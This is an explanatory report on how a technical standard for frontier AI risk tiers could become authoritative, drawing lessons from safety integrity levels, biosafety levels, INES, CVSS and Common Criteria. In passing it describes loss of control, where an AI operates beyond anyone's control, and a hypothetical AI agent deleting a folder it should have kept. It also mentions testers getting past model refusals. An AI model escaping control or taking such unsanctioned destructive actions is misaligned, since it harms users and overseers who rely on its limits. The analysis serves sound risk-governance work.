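# What makes a technical standard authoritative for advanced AI risk tiers

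## What are risk tiers, and what does a technical standard do?

Risk tiers sort AI systems by how much harm they could cause and set in advance the safeguards each tier requires. They apply mainly to advanced AI, also called frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them. Many leading AI companies have written their own tiers, and governments and researchers have proposed others. These schemes differ, so several organisations are working towards a technical standard that would let everyone sort systems the same way. A technical standard is a shared document of rules or criteria for repeated use.

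One such effort began when the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports their discussion and sets out much of the basic vocabulary.

### Risk, harm and thresholds

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards, uses this definition and focuses on harm to people. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk more loosely as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer the Guide 51 definition for advanced AI because the main aim there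 is to protect people. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a company could record a delayed product launch in the same risk register as a mass poisoning, because both could affect its objectives.

Caputo and colleagues define risk tiers by expected harm, which is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. In their illustrative grid, which uses invented figures, an 85% chance of fairly trivial harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the trivial harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be too much. An unlikely but serious harm can therefore pose as much risk as a trivial one that is nearly certain.

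Most of the work on tiers concerns remote, severe harms. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the main ones. Models can help someone build a biological or chemical weapon by supplying information about pathogens and chemical agents, including expert-level laboratory instructions. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds such people back. Models can also help attackers by finding weaknesses in software and writing malicious code, although defenders can use the same abilities. Both of these harms involve a person misusing the system, but loss of control can happen without misuse. It means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

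Caputo and colleagues define "loss of control" much more broadly, as any case where an AI pursues goals or takes actions contrary to what its designer or user intended. An AI agent that deletes a folder it should have kept would meet this definition but fall far short of the narrower one. Anyone who grades systems for loss of control has to decide first which definition to use.

The main companies also track AI that automates AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats such AI separately because it has no single path to harm and could make several other risks worse.

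A threshold is the boundary between two tiers. A risk threshold sets that boundary at a certain likelihood and severity of harm. Under US aviation guidance, for example, a failure that would prevent a safe landing may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. Developers of advanced AI seldom have risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which set the boundary at something a model can do, such as running a cyberattack from start to finish, and treat that ability as a proxy for the risk. Testers can check an ability more easily than they can estimate the probability of a disaster, but a capability threshold often leaves out who would use the ability and what defences they would face.

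### From test result to safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. Some safeguards protect the model, especially its weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model and which a thief could copy. Others apply when people use the model, such as refusing dangerous requests, monitoring use, and limiting who gets access.

Suppose a company is about to train a new general-purpose model. It cannot test the model yet, so it forecasts the model's abilities from the computing power, data and design it plans to use, and assigns a provisional tier. The security safeguards for that tier have to be in place when training starts, because thieves could steal the weights during training.

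Testers examine what the model can do in biology partway through training and again at the end. They give two groups of people without specialist training a harmless task that stands in for weapons work. One group can only search the internet, while the other can also use the model. The group with the model does clearly better, and researchers call the difference uplift.

Under capability thresholds, that result may be enough to put the model in the high tier, because it shows that the model gives novices real help. Under risk thresholds, assessors must also estimate how many people would want to misuse the model, how skilled those people are, how likely they are to get past its refusals, and how much damage would follow. A company knows little about some of this, and Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to study malicious groups.

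A risk estimate can be too low because measurements contain error and testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do. A careful scheme therefore includes a safety buffer, a margin that puts a system into the higher tier even if its estimate falls slightly below the threshold. Caputo and colleagues want the buffer to match the size of the likely error and to widen as the tiers become more dangerous.

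Because the model is in the high tier, the company has to act. The rules may specify the required safeguards or let the company choose any combination that reduces the risk enough. Caputo and colleagues see a case for both approaches. Letting companies choose rewards those that find cheaper or better safeguards, but fixed requirements may be wiser while the science is young and regulators do not trust companies to weigh cost against danger.

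Our imaginary company trains the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, adds monitoring, and asks testers to defeat both. The testers are now probing the residual risk, which remains with the safeguards in place. The risk before any safeguards is the inherent risk. If the residual risk is acceptable, the company can release the model. If the testers keep getting past the refusals, the company has to withhold the model until it has better safeguards. A reader who sees only "high tier" in an announcement cannot tell which of the two risks the company has graded.

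A model's tier can also change after release. If someone discovers a new way to get past its refusals, or builds a tool that extends what it can do, the company has to assess the model again.

### What counts as a technical standard

The most formal definition of a standard comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2 and is reproduced in the IEC's online vocabulary, in Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013). It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, in order to achieve the best possible order in some context. According to an accompanying note, standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. This condition is hard to meet for AI risk tiers because researchers still disagree about much of the science.

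ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) dominate international work among the recognised standards bodies. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, estimate that the two together account for about 80 percent of international product standards. They work on AI standards through a joint committee. CEN and CENELEC (together, CEN-CENELEC) are European standards organisations whose AI standards are meant to support the EU's AI Act.

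*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, quotes a broader definition from a 2011 work by Büthe and Mattli. It covers rules set by expert bodies that prescribe, formally or de facto, the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product. Under a definition like this, wide use can substitute for official approval. Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc format, for example, became standards because they won in the market.

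Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, set the broad definition aside because it covers too many kinds of document to analyse at once. That choice suits their study of formal standards bodies but suits risk tiers less well, because much of the detailed guidance on testing advanced AI comes from outside those bodies and, as Roberts and Ziosi observe, often works much like a formal standard.

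Two government organisations are important sources of evidence about the risks of advanced AI. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) evaluates models for dangers such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Department of Commerce that also helps industry write voluntary standards. In May 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the center, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute is the British government's body for testing advanced AI and researching its risks.

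### The parts of a tier standard

The table sorts standards into four kinds by the job they do. Its AI examples come from Roberts and Ziosi, and the screw-thread example comes from Büthe and Mattli.

| Kind of standard | What it fixes | Example | Use in a tier standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of terms | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts | One meaning for "uplift", "severe harm" or "loss of control" |
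| Test method | How to measure something | ISO/IEC TS 12791, which includes measures of bias in AI systems | A common procedure for testing dangerous abilities and for attacking safeguards |
| Performance | The level a result must reach | Screw-thread standards that specify how much force a joint can bear | The thresholds, and how well safeguards must hold |
| Management system | How an organisation runs its processes | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | Who assesses a model, when they repeat the assessment, and who can stop a release |

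A full tier standard would have to combine all four. Two companies could both follow ISO/IEC 42001 and put the same model in different tiers, because a management standard lets each company set its own thresholds. Common thresholds would not help much without a common test, since a company could stay below them by choosing a test that gives its model a lower score. If companies shared a test but no thresholds, their scores would be comparable, but they would not be committed to doing anything in response.

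Some of these parts exist, though mostly for other purposes. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk date from before advanced AI and address narrow systems, which do a single job. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in early 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. A draft on measuring uplift followed in November, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February 2027.

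Even the vocabulary is changing. "SI" in that title stands for super intelligence. NIST (2025) described the center's job as harnessing and securing commercial AI systems, and the current description of the same job replaces "AI" with "SI".

### Laws, certificates and company policies

People often confuse standards with three other things, the first of which is the law. Standards and laws are both what standards bodies call normative documents, a category that also includes codes of practice in *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body HZN. But Büthe and Mattli stress that nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or regulation adopts it as its technical basis. Lawmakers often do this. In the EU, a company that follows the recognised CEN-CENELEC standards for the AI Act will have a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities will presume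 that it meets the legal requirements those standards cover.

A certificate states that someone has checked a thing against a standard and found that it complies. The checking, whether by test, audit or certification, is called conformity assessment. A certificate is evidence only about what the assessor examined, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not about whether a particular model could help someone make a weapon.

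A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve that companies published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and noted that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. That gives a framework some legal weight, but the company alone still writes it and can change it. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic changed its framework in February 2026, dropping cyberattacks as a category without ever having settled a threshold for them.

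### The same label from different hands

When fire destroyed much of Baltimore in the early twentieth century, crews arrived from Philadelphia, Washington and New York. Büthe and Mattli recount that many could only stand and watch because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Baltimore's own crews could connect their hoses, at least within their own neighbourhoods, but the mismatch became a problem when outsiders had to use the same hydrants.

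Similarly, each AI company can use its own tiers to make its own decisions. But Anterola and colleagues find that the thresholds differ substantially and often depend on internal tests, which makes it hard for a third party to compare two companies' requirements or verify that a model has crossed a threshold. In their comparison of cyberattack thresholds, OpenAI's depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm to expect, so the same model can cross one and stay below the other. Unless every company uses "high" to mean the same thing, a regulator or customer learns little from that label without knowing who chose it and how.

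## What does it mean to call a standard the gold standard?

People who want every company to mean the same thing by "high" often ask for a gold standard for AI risk tiers. Caputo and colleagues, for instance, use the phrase for a model that others can adopt and a focal point for discussion. The term originally described a monetary system in which governments fixed the value of their currency to a set quantity of gold. According to *The Gold Standard and the Pyrite Principle*, eighteenth-century markets did not use the phrase to mean excellence. It gained that meaning later, and its use now varies by field.

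### Four uses of the phrase

Doctors often use "gold standard" for the best available test for a disease, because hardly any test is perfect. When researchers develop a new test, they give it and the established test to the same patients and count how often the results match. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) calls the established test the reference standard and reserves "gold standard" for a reference that never errs. That would require a sensitivity of 100%, meaning the test flags everyone who is ill, and a specificity of 100%, meaning it clears everyone who is healthy.

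In measurement, the nearest equivalent to a gold standard is a primary standard, which sits at the top of a chain of comparisons. JCGM's *primary measurement standard*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, allows a primary standard to be an object that people choose by convention. For example, until May 2019 the kilogram was the mass of one metal cylinder in Sèvres, France. According to NIST's *Kilogram*, that mass was by definition exactly one kilogram, even if the cylinder gained or lost material. Over a century, most of its official copies grew heavier relative to it, by about 50 micrograms on average, and nobody could tell how much of the gap came from the copies and how much from the original. Scientists have since tied the kilogram to the Planck constant, a fixed quantity in physics.

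National laboratories compared their own kilograms with the cylinder, then used those kilograms to calibrate other weights. An unbroken, documented chain like this is called traceability. JCGM warns in *metrological traceability* that a traceable result can still contain mistakes or be too imprecise for its purpose.

Regulators use "gold standard" for a benchmark that others copy. The G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It published 40 recommendations the following year, and countries well beyond its membership have written their laws to match. FATF (2012) describes the current version as an international standard that countries should adapt to their circumstances. Assessors can check whether a country's laws follow the recommendations, but they cannot determine from that check whether the recommendations reduce money laundering.

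In marketing, "gold standard" is only praise. A company that calls its own safety framework the gold standard has not identified a benchmark that others use to measure theirs. The phrase is a little more informative in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), where it labels an A on a scale that runs down to F. The rubric has published criteria, although the paper concedes that many of them are hard to measure objectively.

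A tier standard for advanced AI would need features of the gold standards in measurement, medicine and regulation. Its thresholds would be partly conventions, like the kilogram, because people have to choose where "high" begins. Whether a particular model is above that threshold is a question of fact, and assessors can get it wrong, as doctors can get a diagnosis wrong. The standard would also be of little use unless companies and governments copied it.

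### How an accepted reference can be wrong

Suppose that 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, take the accepted reference test for an illness. The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it finds 90 of the ill people and wrongly flags 45 of the healthy ones.

| | Reference test positive | Reference test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
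| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Someone then invents a perfect test, which flags exactly the 100 people who are ill. Researchers who trust the reference believe that 135 people are ill. The new test flags only 90 of those, so its sensitivity appears to be 90/135, or 66.7%. It clears 855 of the 865 people whom the reference cleared, so its specificity appears to be 98.8%. The researchers would conclude that the new test misses a third of all cases. They might well reject it, even though the 45 patients it seems to miss are healthy and the 10 it seems to flag by mistake are ill.

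A worse test could score higher in this comparison. If it made all the same mistakes as the reference, it would score 100% on both measures while missing a tenth of the ill people.

Researchers can correct the distortion if they know how often the reference is wrong, using formulas that Sherwin (2022) derives in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. The true number of ill people equals the total times the reference's specificity, minus the number of negative results on the reference, all divided by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Here that gives (950 − 865) / 0.85, which is 100. But researchers can know the reference's error rates only if someone has already measured it against something better. Several of these correction methods also assume that the two tests' errors are independent, as *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with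 an imperfect reference standard* points out.

Real tests have the same problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that judged chest scans for COVID-19 against a single laboratory swab test. The scans appeared to have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 25%. But swab tests can miss early infections, so some of the scans' apparent false positives may have been real cases.

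Growing the bacteria in cell culture became the first gold standard for detecting chlamydia in the 1970s, according to *Addressing Challenges in Chlamydia trachomatis Detection*. A positive culture was very reliable, but *Diagnostic Procedures to Detect Chlamydia trachomatis Infections* puts the detection rate of culture at 60% to 80% at best, even with experienced technicians. More sensitive tests that detect the bacteria's genetic material arrived in the 1990s. If they were judged against culture, any infection they found that culture had missed would have looked like an error. These tests have since replaced culture as the gold standard, according to *Evaluation of a Chlamydia trachomatis-specific, commercial, real-time PCR*.

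### What could serve as the reference for AI risk?

Doctors can often find out later whether a patient was ill, but nobody can observe the probability that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe, and waiting to see what happens is a poor substitute. If one model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance, the first has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and the second about a 99% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence about which model was ten times as dangerous. Safeguards make the evidence even harder to interpret. If a company puts a model in the high tier and restricts it heavily, and no harm follows, either the restrictions worked or the model was never that dangerous.

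Some of medicine's methods for working without a perfect reference carry over to AI, such as checking a test against later events. This looks most promising for cyberattacks, because Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause minor, reported harms there before it causes major ones. They call these incidents "practical evaluations" of the technology. A biological attack that killed millions might come without smaller incidents as warnings.

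Another way to set a gold standard is to ask a panel of experts. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* used one to test how well AI diagnoses intensive care patients. Three senior specialists diagnosed each case independently, and a wider group settled their disagreements. The researchers treated the result as the gold standard, partly because the three agreed well on the main diagnosis (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This agreement shows that the doctors were consistent, but they could all have made the same mistake. They were also judging illnesses they had seen many times, whereas no expert has seen an AI-enabled pandemic. The AI grading rubric treats expert opinion as weaker than empirical evidence, in part because experts may be biased.

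Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also describe composite references, which combine several imperfect tests under a rule fixed in advance. For biological risk, assessors might combine an uplift study with a detailed examination by specialists, and use the result to judge a cheap automated test. They would have to leave the automated test out of the composite, or they would partly be comparing it with itself.

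Another option is latent class analysis, a statistical method that estimates each test's error rate from the pattern of agreement among several tests. But statistical models with different assumptions about shared errors can all fit the data well and still produce different estimates. With so few advanced AI models to test, it would be hard to tell which assumptions were right.

It may be most practical to validate one link at a time. Testers could check whether a biology exam separates trained virologists from novices, then whether a model's score on that exam predicts how much it helps people in an uplift study. But uplift studies are expensive, so a company might run them only on models that the exam flags as dangerous. It would then miss the dangerous models that the exam had cleared, and the exam would look more sensitive than it was. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same problem in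 medicine, where it is called verification bias. Running the uplift study on some of the cleared models as well would help expose it. The last link, from uplift in a study to deaths in the world, would still rest largely on argument.

### Where a standard gets its authority

The best reason to trust a standard is evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure, but for AI risk that evidence will be incomplete for a long time. People may also accept a standard because a fair process produced it, because the law backs it, or because everyone else already uses it.

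The best-known account of a fair process comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on technical barriers to trade obliges governments to base their regulations on international standards, though Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, note that it leaves them some choice about which ones. That made it important to know what counts as an international standard. In 2000 the responsible WTO committee agreed on six principles for developing one, which still appear in the compilation of its decisions that the WTO (2017) published:

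- **Openness:** relevant bodies from all WTO members can take part without discrimination.
- **Transparency:** outsiders can see plans and drafts early enough to comment on them.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour any supplier, country or region, and participants try to reconcile their differences.
- **Relevance and effectiveness:** the standard meets real regulatory and market needs and takes account of scientific and technical developments.
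- **Coherence:** standards bodies coordinate to avoid conflicting standards.
- **Development dimension:** standards bodies take account of the obstacles that developing countries face and help them participate.

Weiss (2016) reads the decision as meaning that the process makes a standard international, regardless of the name of the body that issues it. Only one of the decision's six principles, relevance and effectiveness, directly addresses whether a standard works. A committee could follow the other five and still set AI thresholds that have little to do with danger.

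A formally open standards process does not guarantee balanced participation. The political scientist Tim Büthe reports in *Engineers as Visionaries?* that engineers who have served on standards committees commonly worry that civil society groups are mostly absent. The people a standard is meant to protect can then object only after the experts have misunderstood what they wanted. The law professor Nina Mendelson argues in *Engineer Rulers?* that lawmakers should look closely at who could take part, and how openly the drafting happened, before they turn private standards into legal obligations.

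### Why people follow rules that nobody has to follow

Kerwer (2005), in *Rules that many use*, attributes the influence of voluntary standards to the expertise behind them and to enforcement by public and private actors. Hülsse and Kerwer (2007), in *Global Standards in Action*, explain how expertise and enforcement work together. Most users cannot check expert advice, so they accept it as correct, and a standard-setter with a reputation for expertise can avoid arguing its case. Following an accepted standard also gives users some protection when things go wrong.

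The enforcement usually comes from third parties. A multinational company may require its suppliers to follow ISO's quality standards, for example, and the EU turned voluntary international accounting standards into obligations for many firms. Hülsse and Kerwer think such pressure can strengthen a standard people already respect but cannot make up for a lack of respect.

Büthe and Mattli give more weight to incentives and institutions. Firms comply because customers look for a standard or because a big buyer, sometimes a government agency, will not order without it. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they add that many fields have one organisation that everybody recognises as the rule-maker, and the standards it adopts become the global rules. They describe the work inside such organisations as politics in technical language. Groups that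 hear about proposals early and present a unified position have more influence, which has favoured Europeans in product standards and Americans in financial ones.

The historians JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy are more optimistic. Their book *Engineering Rules* portrays standard setting as separate from commerce and politics, with engineers trying to serve the public good. An essay in the same tradition, *Voluntary Standard Setting* (2015), argues that many consensus standards become "all-but-authoritative" partly because democratic governments regard the balanced process as legitimate, perhaps as legitimate as legislation. Convenience matters too, since governments can cite the standards in their contracts. Büthe doubts that standard setting is so separate from commerce and politics. Engineers tell him that newcomers expect a purely technical exercise and often leave in frustration when they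 meet commercial interests, coalitions and personal clashes. He admits that his sample is unscientific, and Yates and Murphy soften their claim by the end of the book.

All of these accounts explain why people follow a standard, not whether it is right. If Hülsse and Kerwer are correct, belief in the expertise behind a standard is enough for users to follow it. That should worry anyone who hopes to rely on an AI tier standard, since very few of its users could check the science themselves.

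### When the sources of authority come apart

FATF had experts and influence long before it had a fair process. More than 130 specialists took part in its first round of work, and they agreed on the recommendations in less than a year. Non-members had no say, but FATF still expected them to comply. In 2000 it published a blacklist of 15 uncooperative countries and territories, later adding eight more, and threatened that its members would cut those places off from their financial systems. Most quickly changed their rules. But the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank refused to join the effort unless FATF suspended the list, and it gave up the practice in 2002. Around the same time it admitted new members, including Brazil and South Africa, and consulted banks more.

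Hülsse and Kerwer suggested from this case that standards generally go through a life cycle in which experts write strong rules, outsiders win a say, and bargaining then weakens the result. FATF's later history only partly fits this pattern. The larger organisation adopted new recommendations in 2012 and has kept updating them, most recently in June 2026. It has also gone back to publishing lists of high-risk countries, so coercion has lasted better than they expected.

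A standard that experts agree on may also go unused. Büthe and Mattli describe a crash-test dummy for side impacts that experts introduced in 2004 with American and European participation. Years later, American and European regulators still required different dummies, so carmakers had to test everything at least twice. In another of their examples, a Japanese product safety association adopted a ski standard in 1986 at the request of the country's young ski industry. The stated reason was that Japanese snow was different. No foreign manufacturer met the standard, so foreign skis could not get a safety seal.

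ISO 14001, a standard for how organisations manage their effects on the environment, is the most troubling precedent for AI. Companies around the world have adopted it. But *Private Standards and Public Governance*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese (The Regulatory Review, 2019), cites a statistical study by Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski in which firms that adopted it made only very slight improvements in toxic emissions and legal compliance. Prakash and Potoski had emissions to compare. If every leading AI company adopted a tier standard that worked no better, nobody would have a count of catastrophes from which to tell.

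## How did risk scales in other fields become authoritative?

A risk scale, unlike ISO 14001, requires someone to assign a specific plant, laboratory or product to a level, and other people then act on the result. Five such scales became the reference in their fields, some long before anyone had checked whether two assessors would assign the same level.

### Safety integrity levels

Many factories and machines have automatic systems to prevent accidents, such as a valve that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the pressure gets too high. IEC 61508, first published in the late 1990s, defines four levels of required reliability for such systems, called safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 4 is the strictest. The probabilities below follow a reference chart from PR electronics, a company that makes industrial instruments.

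| Level | Systems needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Resulting cut in risk | Systems in frequent or constant use: chance of a dangerous failure in any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
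| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Each level is ten times stricter than the one below it. Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the safety system to the risk they are willing to accept. Suppose the boiler would burst once in ten years if nothing cut off its fuel, and the owner will accept one burst in 20,000 years. The valve has to make bursts 2,000 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 2,000 emergencies, which puts it in SIL 3.

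Engineers often lack such precise figures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes numerical and qualitative methods for choosing a level, to be selected according to the industry and the circumstances. One method uses points. In an example from Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a guide to a related standard for machinery, a hazard scores 3 for severity, 4 for frequency, 5 for probability and 5 for avoidability, because nobody could avoid the harm. The last three scores add up to 14, and a chart converts 14 points at severity 3 into SIL 3. Near a boundary between levels, a one-point disagreement between two engineers can change the result by a level.

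According to the engineering company ABB, the plant's operator sets the target and the supplier designs equipment to meet it. This makes the levels useful in contracts, because an operator can order a SIL 3 shut-off system and expect any supplier to know what that means. Other standards, such as IEC 61511 for refineries and chemical plants, applied the levels to particular industries.

The probabilities cover only random hardware failures, such as a worn-out part. According to itemis, a software company, nobody can meaningfully put a probability on a mistake in the specification or the software, so IEC 61508 adds requirements at each level for how engineers develop the system. The probabilities also don't cover sabotage. In 2017 attackers planted malicious software, known as Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

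### Biosafety levels

Biosafety levels describe how a laboratory contains the microbes it handles. At level 1, people work at an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At level 4, they work on agents such as Ebola virus in sealed laboratories, often in suits with their own air supply. The main American reference is a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued in 1984.

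A laboratory's level depends on its planned work as well as on the microbe. A laboratory can usually test blood samples for HIV at level 2, for example, but needs level 3 to grow the virus on an industrial scale. The foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* calls this kind of risk assessment the manual's core principle, because no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions. A committee at the institution that wants to do the work usually decides the level.

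The manual is officially only advice. Its foreword says that it is not a regulatory document, but that some people may use it as one. The previous edition, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, already said the manual had become "the code of practice for biosafety".

Research funding helped make safety advice mandatory. In 1976 NIH issued guidelines for genetic engineering that divided laboratories into four levels of physical containment. Institutions that accept NIH funding for such research must follow the guidelines or risk losing the money. Scientists at American universities therefore worked under a four-level system for years before the 1984 manual appeared.

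Elsewhere, many laboratories follow the World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual*, which one description calls a de facto global standard that has encouraged countries to write their own codes of practice. Its fourth edition recommends that laboratories match precautions to the actual risk of each piece of work. This should make the precautions fit better, but an outsider can learn less from a single number.

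A biosafety level describes the room and the working practices, but dangerous microbes can still leave the room by mistake. In 2014, a high-containment laboratory at CDC itself sent anthrax samples to colleagues in less protected laboratories. The senders believed they had killed the bacteria, but their method was unreliable, and dozens of staff may have been exposed to live anthrax. The manual's sixth edition added an appendix on killing microbes and verifying that the method worked.

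### The International Nuclear Event Scale

In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to design a scale for nuclear accidents. According to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009), the aim was to communicate how much an event mattered for safety. The scale's main users were therefore journalists and the public, who needed to tell a minor fault from a disaster.

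The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) has seven levels. The IAEA leaflet *INES* calls levels 1 to 3 incidents and levels 4 to 7 accidents, and describes each level as about ten times as severe as the one below it. Officials in the country where the event happened choose the level based on the harm to people and the environment, the damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the loss of safety measures meant to prevent an accident.

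Governments adopted the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) because they needed to explain accidents quickly and in the same terms as their neighbours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *INES Rating Information and User's Manual* still describes it as a tool for prompt communication with the public. A rating does not by itself require anyone to evacuate a town or shut down a reactor, which probably made the scale easier for governments to accept.

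The accident at Fukushima in Japan showed how unstable an early rating can be. On 12 March 2011, the day after the tsunami, Japan's nuclear regulator gave one reactor a provisional rating of 4. On 18 March it rated three reactors at 5 each. On 12 April it combined the three into a single event, added up their releases and rated the accident 7. Much of the radioactive material had already escaped by 18 March, so the later rating mainly reflected better estimates and a different way of counting, even though a rise from 5 to 7 implies an accident a hundred times worse on a scale where each level is ten times more severe than the last.

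The scale also stops at 7, so Chernobyl, in 1986, has the same rating as Fukushima, although Chernobyl released roughly ten times as much radioactive material. By the scale's own logic, the two accidents belong a level apart. Many lesser events have never been rated, which limits the scale's use as a historical record.

### CVSS

Software companies discover far more security weaknesses than they can fix at once. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, gives each weakness a score from 0 to 10 so that people can decide which to fix first. An advisory council to the US government developed it, and FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it.

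In version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the assessor answers eight questions, including whether an attacker can attack over a network, whether the attack requires a user to do something, and how badly it would affect the confidentiality of data. A formula turns the answers into a base score. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, those from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, those from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and those above 8.9 are critical.

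CVSS spread partly because NIST put a score beside each entry in its public database of vulnerabilities. Others then built rules on the scores. For example, the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, requires those businesses to have their systems scanned regularly. An external scan generally passes only if it finds no vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or higher.

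Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested whether different people reach the same CVSS score. They first asked experienced users which questions and kinds of weakness caused arguments. They then recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work and had each score four of eight real cases, in random order.

On some questions the participants hardly agreed. Only 58% gave the official answer that a malicious script stored on a website, which runs whenever someone opens the page, needs a user to do something. The agreement score was 0.02 out of a possible 1, about what random answers would produce. Participants also disagreed about Scope, which is whether an attack can do damage beyond the weak component. In all five cases where the researchers examined Scope, answers split about 60 to 40 and agreement stayed below 0.1. "If you ask 10 people for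 their opinion you get 10 coin tosses," one participant wrote. Agreement on how an attacker would reach the target was better in one case, at 0.75.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original cases again, mixed with two new ones. 68% of them put at least one old case in a different severity band, and 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed. Because the same people rated the same cases differently, differences in training or employer cannot fully explain the inconsistency.

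These figures probably overstate how unreliable CVSS is in general, because the researchers chose cases and questions that experts had found difficult. But the cases included the three most dangerous types of software weakness on a widely used 2022 list. Wunder and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, in which participants scored mostly random cases under an older version of CVSS, and 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the one in NIST's database.

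Years of experience made no difference to accuracy in the Wunder study. People who consulted the official documentation while scoring were more accurate, though about 30% of participants had never read it. One participant described forcing a low score by arbitrarily answering that an attacker would need physical access.

FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk, yet 56% of participants used it in their risk assessments. About 85% thought its scores were inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. One participant complained that clients ask for CVSS because they know it, even for problems it does not suit.

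FIRST dropped the Scope question in version 4.0 of the system, published in November 2023. But NIST has become less of an independent check. In April 2026 it announced that it would no longer routinely add its own score when the organisation that submitted a vulnerability, often the maker of the faulty software, had already supplied one. At the time, NIST was dealing with a large backlog that had built up since early 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

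### Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, which several North American and European governments wrote together in the 1990s. A company that wants a certificate describes its product's security features and the conditions in which people will use it. An accredited laboratory checks that the product matches this description, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work. Seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, set how thoroughly the laboratory must check.

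People easily misread these levels, because a higher level means that a product was checked more thoroughly, not that it is necessarily more secure. For example, a version of Windows was certified at EAL 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, which isn't true of users on the internet.

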